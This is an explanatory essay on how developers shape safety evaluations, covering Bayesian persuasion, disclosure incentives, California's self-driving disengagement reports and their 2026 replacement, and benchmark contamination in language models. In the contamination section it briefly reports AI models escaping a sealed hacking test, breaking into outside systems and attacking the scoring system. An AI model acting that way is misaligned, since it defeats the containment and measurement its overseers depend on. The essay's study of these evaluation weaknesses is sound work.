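A developer can also affect the outcome before the first run by choosing what kind of test to build. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a person can gain this way while reporting every result truthfully. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report all the findings. The judge knows this and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

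Suppose a developer wants approval for its systems, and a regulator approves any system that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Both initially think each system has a 30% chance of being safe. If 30 of 100 such systems are safe, then without a test the regulator approves none, and with a perfect test it approves the 30 safe ones. The developer gets the most approvals with a test that all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes this test is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves all 60 that pass.

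The regulator knows how the test works and why the developer chose it, and its estimate after a pass is correct. But the test has not improved its decisions. If the regulator had rejected every system, it would have been right about 70 of them. Using the test, it correctly approves 30 and correctly rejects 40, which is also 70.

The developer gains because the regulator must either approve a system or reject it. When a system fails the test, the regulator's estimate that it is safe drops from 30% to zero, but this doesn't hurt the developer, since the regulator would have rejected a system at 30% anyway. When a system passes, the estimate rises just enough for the regulator to approve it. The average estimate stays at 30% whichever test the developer chooses. If the regulator allowed a system's use in proportion to its estimated safety, the developer would gain nothing on average from choosing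 one test over another.

A test that misses three in seven unsafe systems can look ordinary. Its environment might leave about 37% of failures uncovered and catch 90% of the rest. A developer could create that gap by deliberately leaving out an awkward part of the threat or by honestly overlooking it.

A stricter bar forces the developer to build a more informative test. If the regulator requires a 90% chance of safety, the developer needs a likelihood ratio of 21, so only one unsafe system in 21 may pass. Of the 100 systems, the 30 safe ones and about three unsafe ones now pass, and the approval rate falls from 60% to 33%. The regulator is right about nearly 97 systems instead of 70. It can therefore gain by setting a bar above the level at which it would otherwise approve, as long as it still rejects a system with only a 60% chance of being safe.

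No number of runs in a single environment with a 40% gap could produce a ratio of 21, but one pass in each of four environments with independent gaps of that size would produce a ratio of about 22. A high threshold can therefore give a developer a reason of its own to look for other test builders. But if nobody can build tests good enough to meet the threshold, the regulator will reject safe systems along with unsafe ones.

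The calculation makes strong assumptions about both sides. The regulator has to understand the test, and Kamenica (2019) limits the theory to decision-makers who know how the information was produced and respond to it rationally. A regulator that underestimates the coverage gap will approve systems it should have rejected. The developer has to commit to a test and report any result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of rules that create something like this commitment. Major medical journals consider only clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone, and American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused.

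Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication, including one that lets the sender keep secrets, would gain the sender more from a rational audience, so the 60% approval rate is the maximum in the example. Real developers probably don't design tests so precisely, and many of them want to know about dangers for their own sake. The result is still useful because it separates honesty in reporting from the choice of what to test. A developer that hires an outside laboratory to run the test keeps its advantage if it still chooses the design.

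### What silence gives away

Developers often know more than outsiders because they have tested earlier versions, and they can keep some of the results private. Economic theory suggests that outsiders should assume the worst about results that developers withhold. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples who cannot lie but can be vague. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are inside. If the label promises at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague.

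*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gets the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. Buyers assume that whatever is missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best policy is to reveal everything. By the same reasoning, if everybody knows that a developer ran five safety tests but its system card covers only four, readers should suspect that the fifth went badly.

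This works only if outsiders know which tests exist. In Milgrom's model, buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and in Grossman's, they know that the seller has the information. Suppose a reader thinks a system is 50% likely to be safe and suspects that the developer may have run one more test, which safe systems always pass and unsafe ones pass 10% of the time. The developer would publish a pass and hide a fail. If the developer publishes nothing, a reader who is certain that the test took place can conclude that the system is unsafe. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that it took place should lower the probability of safety to 34%, and one who puts that chance at 10% should lower it only to 48%. Hiding a failed test that hardly anyone suspects therefore has little effect on readers' confidence in the system, and outsiders seldom have a full list of a company's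 internal tests.

Limited attention creates a similar problem even when outsiders know about every test. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman presents the most favourable items, and a rational buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst item shown. A developer can likewise choose which results to include when it writes the summary of a long system card.

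People are also less suspicious of missing information than the theory assumes. In a simple disclosure game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders tended to reveal favourable information and withhold the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports get little such feedback, since they rarely find out what a developer left out.

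### Bad news from the developer

Developers have an interest in finding their systems safe, so readers should give more weight to their reports of danger than to their reports of safety. Suppose a hypothetical company reports danger for half of its dangerous systems and 1% of its safe ones, and reports the rest as safe. A dangerous system is then 50 times as likely as a safe one to be reported as dangerous, while a safe system is only about twice as likely as a dangerous one to be reported as safe.

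In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, if the developer uses the test that serves it best and a result still leads the regulator to the decision the developer least wants, the regulator can be certain that the decision is right. In the example with 100 systems, no safe system fails, because failing one would lose the developer an approval and gain it nothing.

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity is better evidence than an equally confident reassurance would have been, because the rating went partly against the company's interest. But calling a model dangerous also advertises its power, and some customers want a model that is good at finding security flaws. OpenAI may also have expected outsiders to discover the skill soon after release, which would have made hiding it risky.

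The rating gives some reason to think that OpenAI would also have reported a bad result in AI self-improvement if it had found one. But it gives no reason to think that the self-improvement tests could have found every relevant ability.

### Reputation and liability

A developer that gives false reassurance may lose business later. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, describes a model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect their future profits. The same motive should make a developer careful about its tests if customers will stop believing it after a mistake. This works well for frequent and visible failures, such as a coding agent deleting its users' files, but badly for rare disasters. A company that overlooks a one-in-a-thousand annual risk has a 97% chance of going 30 years without the disaster,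 with its reputation intact.

Liability can help when outsiders cannot judge a test. Grossman considers a market in which buyers cannot verify a product's quality but can see whether it breaks down. A seller who knows the product is good can promise to cover breakdowns at little expense, so buyers become suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified harms. It would then have a financial reason to look for gaps in its tests, including gaps that no outsider knows about.

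Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. The harm done with an AI model also depends on who uses it and for what, so a full warranty would make the developer liable for what its customers do with the model. A company also can't pay out more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of liability is weakest for the catastrophes that dangerous-capability tests are supposed to rule out.

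## Self-driving cars and the disengagement reports

A company can't quietly drop a bad result if the law makes it publish every result. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report how far the cars drove each year and how often the self-driving system switched off because of a failure or for safety, which the state called a disengagement. The companies still chose the roads and, to a large extent, what to count. In early 2020, Claims Journal described the figures as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished the reports in April 2026.

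### What the reports covered

The original rule, which Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reproduces in full, defines a disengagement as either the self-driving mode switching off after a failure in the technology is detected, or the test driver switching it off because "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" a person to take over immediately. Companies had to report how many disengagements occurred each month and the circumstances, including the type of road and the weather. They also had to report the miles each car drove in self-driving mode.

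Companies did not have to divide the miles in their disengagement reports by type of road. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, reported 12 disengagements on highways and 112 on streets for 2016. Readers could not calculate a separate rate for highways and streets without knowing how far the cars had driven on each.

California's disengagement reporting rule covered only tests on the state's public roads. Honda and Volkswagen reported no miles for 2016 because they had tested on private courses or in other states, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo drove nearly two million miles nationwide in 2017, but only 352,545 of them in California. Simulated driving didn't count either. The start-up Aurora was running more than 750,000 simulated tests a day by early 2020, but its cars had driven themselves only 13,429 miles on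 public roads the previous year.

The largest omission from the reports came later, when companies began to carry paying passengers. That requires a deployment permit, but companies had to report disengagements only for cars under a testing permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, gives Waymo's California mileage as 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. All companies combined drove about nine million test miles in the year to November 2025.

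### The same car on different roads

Suppose a car disengages 0.05 times per 1,000 miles on highways and once per 1,000 miles in cities. If it does 90% of its driving on highways, its overall rate is 0.145 per 1,000 miles (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1). If it does 90% in cities, the rate is 0.905, about six times higher. A rival that disengages half as often on both kinds of road, but does 90% of its driving in cities, would report about 0.45 and look three times worse than the first car did when driving mostly on highways.

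In the year to November 2017, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had more than four times Waymo's disengagement rate. Bigelow (2018) notes in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* that Cruise had driven over 125,000 of its 131,676 miles in San Francisco. Waymo had driven mostly in and around suburban Mountain View, at least in 2016. The difference in streets probably explains some of the gap, but nobody could tell from the reports how much.

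A company could also change its own disengagement rate by driving different routes. Starsky, a self-driving truck developer, explained in HackerNoon's *Why Miles per Disengagement Misses the Point as an Autonomous Vehicle Success* that it might have several disengagements one week on a difficult new highway and none the next on an easy, familiar route, without having made any progress.

Companies that sought out difficult situations had the worst disengagement rates. In 2017, Bosch reported 598 disengagements in 1,454 miles, and Mercedes-Benz reported 842 in 1,088 miles. Bosch said that its engineers were concentrating on rare and difficult situations, which is a sensible way to find faults. Together the two companies drove 0.5% of the test miles in California that year and reported 62% of the disengagements, so the statewide average of one disengagement every 220 miles was a poor measure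 of any company's cars.

### Which takeovers counted

Waymo (2016) told the DMV that its cars switched out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, but reported 124 disengagements. The DMV had intended companies to leave some events out. When it adopted the definition of a disengagement, it explained that it did not want a report of every "common or routine" event.

Waymo told its test drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt about safety, and for other reasons such as passenger comfort. The car recorded what led up to each takeover. Engineers could replay the event in a simulator Waymo had built, to predict what the car and the people around it would have done if the driver had not taken over. They could also run thousands of variations with different speeds, timings and angles. Waymo used this process to decide which events had "safety significance".

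Google had used the same method for its first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. It counted 69 takeovers by drivers as necessary for safety, and in its simulations, the car hit something in 13 of them. Waymo did not explain how the result of a replay affected whether it reported a takeover. But under the rule, reporting depended on whether safety had required the driver to step in, and a replay is a natural way to judge that.

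There is good reason to allow some judgement about which takeovers count. If all of them counted against a company, it would have an incentive to tell its drivers to wait longer before grabbing the wheel. Waymo's drivers could be cautious because engineers sorted the takeovers afterwards.

Small changes in how engineers judge takeovers can have a large effect on the published disengagement rate. If drivers take over 5,000 times and engineers judge 2% of the takeovers necessary, the company reports 100. If slightly stricter engineers judge 3% necessary, it reports 150. The simulator can also contain the same mistakes as the driving software. If Waymo's engineers misunderstood how cyclists behave at junctions, they might build that misunderstanding into both the software and the simulated cyclists, and the replay would then show a safe outcome that would not have happened on the street. Running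 thousands of variations would not correct for this unless some of them included the behaviour the engineers had overlooked.

Waymo also set the thresholds for how serious a detected fault had to be before a car handed control to its driver. Its overall rate fell by 75%, from 0.80 disengagements per 1,000 miles in Google's first report to 0.20 in 2016. Almost all of the drop was in failures the cars detected themselves, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Necessary takeovers by drivers fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo called its thresholds conservative, and better hardware and software may explain the whole drop, but looser thresholds would have produced the same figures.

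### The record

The table shows some of the totals that Google, Waymo and Cruise reported. Each period ends in November.

| Company and period | Miles in self-driving mode | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2014–15 (14 months) | 424,331 | 341 | 0.80 |
| Waymo, 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 0.20 |
| Waymo, 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 0.18 |
| Cruise, 2017 | 131,676 | 105 | 0.80 |
| Waymo, 2019 | 1,454,137 | 110 | 0.076 |
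| Cruise, 2019 | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |

In 2019 Waymo's cars went 13,219 miles between disengagements and Cruise's went 12,221. Newspapers and investors used such figures to rank companies, but Waymo's lead was only about 8%, which could easily be chance given 110 disengagements at Waymo and 68 at Cruise. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* reports that Cruise went 20,110 miles between disengagements in the second half of the year, which would have put it ahead for that period.

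Cruise's 2017 record is harder to interpret. Its cars went 395 miles between disengagements in the first three months of the reporting year and 5,224 miles in the last three. But Cruise also had 21 of the 27 crashes that companies reported in California that year, and in both September and October it had more crashes than disengagements.

According to Fortune (2017), Cruise told regulators that other cars and a cyclist had hit its vehicles in its six September crashes, and that nobody was hurt. This is consistent with the low number of disengagements, because when another driver rear-ends a test car, the car's technology has not necessarily failed and the test driver may have had no reason to take over.

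But a self-driving car can contribute to such a crash by braking when the driver behind does not expect it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating hard braking by Cruise's cars in December 2022. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* records the recall that followed in 2024 and warns that unexpected braking may cause rear-end collisions. This shows a gap in what the disengagement count covered, because a car could brake badly, get hit and add nothing to the total. It does not establish what happened in 2017.

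### The companies' objections

Waymo (2019) announced, with a chart, that its disengagement rate had halved in a year. A year later, with Cruise close behind, Waymo said that the measure gave no "relevant insights" into its technology and did not distinguish it from competitors. Waymo's later view was more accurate, although the change also suited the company.

Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports him as saying that the measure encouraged companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places, and that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, worried that drivers might hesitate to take over when they should if they knew the public would judge their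 company by its disengagement rate. The measure would then make tests more dangerous as well as less informative.

The DMV agreed with part of this. Its spokesman said in 2020 that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology.

The companies had no public alternative ready, though. Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, told investors there was "no really great way to track" its progress except with its own internal data, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Waymo joins backlash against California self-driving data requirement* (2020). Vogt suggested that companies and regulators review large amounts of raw video. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in self-driving vehicles, thought some objections were valid and others disingenuous, because companies could have explained each disengagement better. In 2016, Waymo's most common cause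 of disengagement, accounting for 51 of 124, was a "software discrepancy". Waymo devised that label, and it gives an outsider almost no idea of what went wrong.

The reports were still of some use. If a company kept to the same streets and the same counting rules for several years, a falling disengagement rate would be reasonable evidence that its software was improving. But outsiders could seldom check whether a company had done both.

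### What replaced the reports

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted new regulations that dropped disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any switch-off of the self-driving system, including routine and precautionary ones. That is broader than the 2014 definition, which was meant to exclude routine events. The better argument for dropping the reports is that the number of disengagements depended so much on companies' choices of route and private judgements.

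The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the new reports, most of which are monthly. The one closest to the old disengagement report covers system failures. A company testing with a driver on board must report each time the driver took over because a malfunction stopped the automated system from driving reliably or degraded its performance. It must give the time, the place to within about 11 metres, and the cause in plain language. It must report the failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so it can no longer leave one out because a replay suggests that the car would have been fine.

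The company still decides whether there was a system failure. Suppose every component works as designed, but the software misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver takes over. Under the old rule, the company had to decide whether safety required the takeover. Under the new one, it must decide whether the misjudgement counts as a malfunction or degraded performance, and an engineer could argue that it does or that it doesn't. The new definition may therefore be narrower than the old one for mistakes of judgement that a good driver would catch.

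For cars without a driver, companies must report immobilisations, which are stops in a traffic lane after which the car can't continue and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report includes how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV had previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. The definition is fairly concrete, but it seems to leave out a car that blocks a street for a long time and then drives off by itself. Some of the stops during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 might not count for this reason, since Waymo's cars stopped on roads where the traffic lights had gone out but eventually completed their trips.

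The braking measure leaves the least to anyone's opinion. A company must report an event if all of these conditions hold:

- the automated system's braking cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour
- the car slows at more than 5 metres per second per second, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second
- the road has a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher.

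A car that slowed at exactly 5 metres per second per second for half a second would lose only 2.5 metres per second of speed, so a reportable event must involve slightly longer or harder braking. The report must name the object that the system identified as the reason for braking, or state that it identified none. This information could reveal the kind of unnecessary braking that the disengagement count missed.

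Engineers can still design around a fixed threshold by making the car brake just below it, which would be an improvement if the hard braking was unnecessary but dangerous if it was needed. A car that should have braked and didn't will not appear in these reports unless it hits something. Many city streets have speed limits of 25 or 30 miles per hour, so the measure also excludes much of the driving in places like central San Francisco. Only companies that are testing must file braking reports, whereas the Assembly's paper lists the other new reports as applying to commercial services as well.

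Companies must still report their miles, now every month and separately for tests with and without a driver, but they still don't have to divide them by type of road. The exact location of each system failure will help the DMV see where failures happen, but without the miles driven there, it can't tell whether a junction has many failures because it is difficult or just because it is busy. No one can calculate a rate of hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more either, since the mileage reports don't separate those roads from others. The car from the earlier example could therefore still improve its overall rate by moving to the highway.

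Companies must give the DMV the full collision reports they must already file with NHTSA, whatever kind of permit they hold. California's requirement will remain if the federal government drops its own. Collision reports leave a company less room than the other measures do to decide what counts as an event, because other people usually know that a crash has happened.

All of these reports come from the companies. The DMV can ask for sensor data and camera footage, which makes a false report riskier, but the DMV has to know what to ask for. Companies may also protect trade secrets by submitting a redacted version for public release. Police officers are a new source of evidence from outside the companies. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours. An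 officer who issues the notice without stopping the car sends a copy directly to the DMV.

### The Cruise video

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise had a video of this. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permits later that month, alleging that Cruise had shown officials only the part up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, reported that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The employees did not mention the dragging and relied on the video to show it. In November 2024 Cruise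 admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service soon afterwards.

The software was also at fault. Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), because after some crashes the software could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Better tests might have found that flaw, but they would not have changed what Cruise told regulators about a crash that had already happened on a public street. An outside test builder can't prevent that kind of reporting failure, so regulators need their own access to the recordings.

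The 2026 rules partly address this by requiring cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and companies to keep that data for three years. The dragging, though, happened after the first impact, outside the period the rules require cars to record. The DMV can ask for further information about any collision and so could demand footage of what followed, but a recorder that met only the minimum might not have any.

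### Crashes in public service

Once a company carries passengers without a safety driver, its safety record no longer depends on which takeovers it counts. The company still picks the city, operating hours and weather, but passengers choose the trips, other road users behave as they like, and nobody has designed the situations the car meets. A mistake can end in a real crash, and crashes and injuries are much closer to what the public cares about than disengagements are.

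Waymo has the most evidence of this kind. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The estimate for serious injuries has a wide margin of error because there were few such crashes.

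The researchers worked for Waymo. They took its crash data from the reports that companies must make to NHTSA, and built the human comparison from police crash records and public mileage data. Outsiders can therefore check much of the calculation, which was never possible with disengagements. Several choices are still open to dispute. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't tell the police about theirs, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. If they raised it too much, Waymo would look safer by comparison than it is. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car.

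A second study partly answers these objections. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared liability insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with a human baseline from Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, based on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Human drivers would be expected to produce about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. The reductions were nearly as large when the comparison was limited to newer human-driven cars.

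Swiss Re and Waymo employees wrote this study together, so it isn't organisationally independent of Waymo. Its errors are partly independent of the first study's, because insurance claims don't depend on whether anybody called the police. The two studies could still share an error, because both comparisons will favour Waymo if its cars avoid some of the dangerous roads that human drivers in the same area use.

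People also disagree about whether such evidence should settle the matter. Schneier presents two arguments in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. A surgeon points out that crashes killed more than 39,000 Americans in a year and send 10,000 people to emergency rooms each day. A computer scientist or consultant behind the book *Driving Intelligence* is disturbed by how many people self-driving trials have already killed or injured. Comparing the safety of human and self-driving cars requires dividing each total by the miles driven.

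### How many miles it takes

Deaths are the outcome people fear most, and they are too rare for a test fleet to measure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in America had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a death rate of r per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is approximately

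e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a company needs them to drive so far without a death that cars with the human death rate would manage it only 5% of the time. If r is the human death rate per mile, that distance is 3.0 / r, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. Any death during that time would raise the number of miles required.

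Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a company would need to see about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error on a count k is roughly 1.96/√k. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo's 56.7 million miles are enough to show a large reduction in injuries, which are common. Human drivers at the 2013 death rate would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even a record of no deaths would be little evidence about how deadly the cars are, because cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have no deaths 54% of the time.

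Test programmes cover far fewer miles. Under California's 2026 rules, a company must complete 50,000 miles at each stage of testing before moving an ordinary car to the next (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A car 100 times as deadly as a human driver would have a 95% chance of driving those 50,000 miles without killing anybody. The DMV also reviews crash and braking data, along with a safety case, which is the company's own structured argument that its cars are safe.

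Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove a car is safe before release by test driving alone, and that they also need methods such as simulation and staged scenarios. The company usually builds those simulations and scenarios itself.

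## Benchmark contamination: when test material reaches training

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that AI developers use to compare language models, and most are public. If a model has trained on the tasks or their answers, or can look them up during the test, its score is no longer a good measure of the skill in question. This is called contamination. A car company can improve its record in a similar way by testing on roads that its software already knows. Contamination often happens by accident, because developers train on far more text than anyone could read.

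### How a model gets the answers

The simplest case is an exact copy of the test in the training data. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data and had tried to filter out test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of the model's reinforcement learning datasets. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

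Training on copies of test material can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a model trained on 10,000 clean examples mixed with three copies of six benchmarks. That model scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on 15,000 clean examples. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored higher still, so a high score alone doesn't show whether a developer trained on test material or on more clean data.

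A developer that deletes exact copies of test material may still leave paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions, as Song, Yan and colleagues point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026). For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The Olmo data contain a function that does this with different wording and layout. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such equivalent for every MBPP problem, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site Codeforces.

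They then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those problems and on the other half, which it had not seen in any form. It did not improve on a different test based on detective stories, but it started close to chance on that test, so this is only weak evidence that the gain was narrow. In a more realistic trial, each problem in the seen half had four rewritten versions among 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data.

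A model that can search the web or read files may also find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one medical benchmark could be retrieved from the web. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, note that this kind of contamination is a property of each run, so a benchmark's developers can't promise that a score on it is uncontaminated. Cutting off the internet usually helps, but in July 2026 models taking a hacking test escaped from their sealed environment and broke into outside systems. OpenAI, which was running the test, first reported that the models had reached an answer key. An independent investigation concluded that the models had been attacking the scoring system.

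### Training on the same design

A developer can also train a model on new tasks that have the same design as the test. Suppose the developer writes a program that generates hacking exercises by combining 20 security flaws with 50 network layouts. It trains the model on 900 of the 1,000 possible exercises and keeps the other 100 for the test. None of the test exercises appears in training, but the model has practised each flaw about 45 times. A high score shows that the model can handle new combinations of familiar flaws and layouts, but it is little evidence that the model can handle a flaw that was not in training.

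Text-matching can't detect contamination from a shared template, because the test and training items have no text in common. Angulo and colleagues point out that such a test item is new even though its template isn't. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't help either if the training tasks come from the same template.

Contamination is most likely when one company makes both the training and the test environments, since its engineers may reuse code between them without intending to raise the score. By contrast, a developer that wants to imitate someone else's test has to work out its design from published examples. It is hard to say how often contamination happens, because outsiders can seldom inspect the environments that leading developers use for reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues' search did not cover them.

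Training of this kind is not always a fault. Spiesberger and colleagues raise the objection that developers may simply want to train on every common kind of task, in which case a model can be useful even if it generalises poorly. A company that wants its model to fix bugs should let it practise fixing bugs. The score is misleading when someone uses it to support a claim about differently designed tasks. Safety claims usually need to cover such tasks, since attackers don't limit themselves to the developer's templates.

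### Looking for contamination

The standard check is to search for text that appears in both the test and the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words. Spiesberger and colleagues used a slower procedure to find training items equivalent to test problems. A program turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and picked out the training items closest to each test problem. A language model then judged whether the two were the same task. When the researchers tried OpenAI's check and other published methods on the equivalents they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

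Both searches require the training data, which most developers keep secret. Outsiders can search the web for test questions instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked up 513 questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained much of the question's wording and the correct answer. This shows that a developer could easily have collected those questions, but not that any developer trained on them.

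Testers can also ask the model for details it could only know from having seen the test. They hide one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject doesn't tell anyone how a question writer worded a wrong answer, so a model that reproduces it exactly has probably seen the question. Some answers are easy to guess, though. If the other options are 10, 20 and 30, the missing one may well be 40. Testers therefore need new questions for comparison. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models filled in the gaps far less often on newly generated questions than on older benchmarks, but that patterns in some of the new questions may have helped them guess.

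*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter version. The researchers gave a test question to four base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, and let them keep writing after they had answered it. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with the correct answer, without having been shown any of it. DeepSeek's base model did this for 9% of the programming problems in HumanEval. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did it for 96% and reproduced the misspelling "examble", which is very hard to explain unless the training data contained a copy. Failing to reproduce a question is much weaker evidence that it was absent from the training data, since a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

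The researchers also looked for signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, knew the hidden scoring rules of a test for coding agents. The model stated rules it had not been given on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. In one case, when asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. This is weaker evidence than the typo, because a model could have learned standard vocal ranges from a music textbook.

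Testers can also compare scores on tasks from before and after a model's training cut-off, the date when its developer stopped collecting data. A lower score on the later tasks suggests contamination, but those tasks may just be harder. A second model can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the first model drops from 70% to 50%, while a model whose cut-off came before both sets of tasks drops from 60% to 52%. The second model can't have trained on either set, so difficulty probably accounts for about 8 points of the first model's 20-point drop, leaving about 12 unexplained. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) includes a similar check that compares models with different cut-offs.

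The relevant date for a test question is when its answer became known, not when someone wrote the question. Angulo and colleagues give the example of predicting which gene causes a disease. If researchers identified the gene before the model's training cut-off, a newly written question about it may test only the model's memory.

### Rebuilding a test from scratch

The most thorough check is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, did this for GSM8k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). GSM8k is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models were scoring over 95% on it.

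People wrote every problem in GSM1k, Scale AI's new test. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. After further checks, the team removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k. This left 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems.

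The team then checked that the two tests were equally hard. People trying to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same amount of time. Two old models that had not trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both tests.

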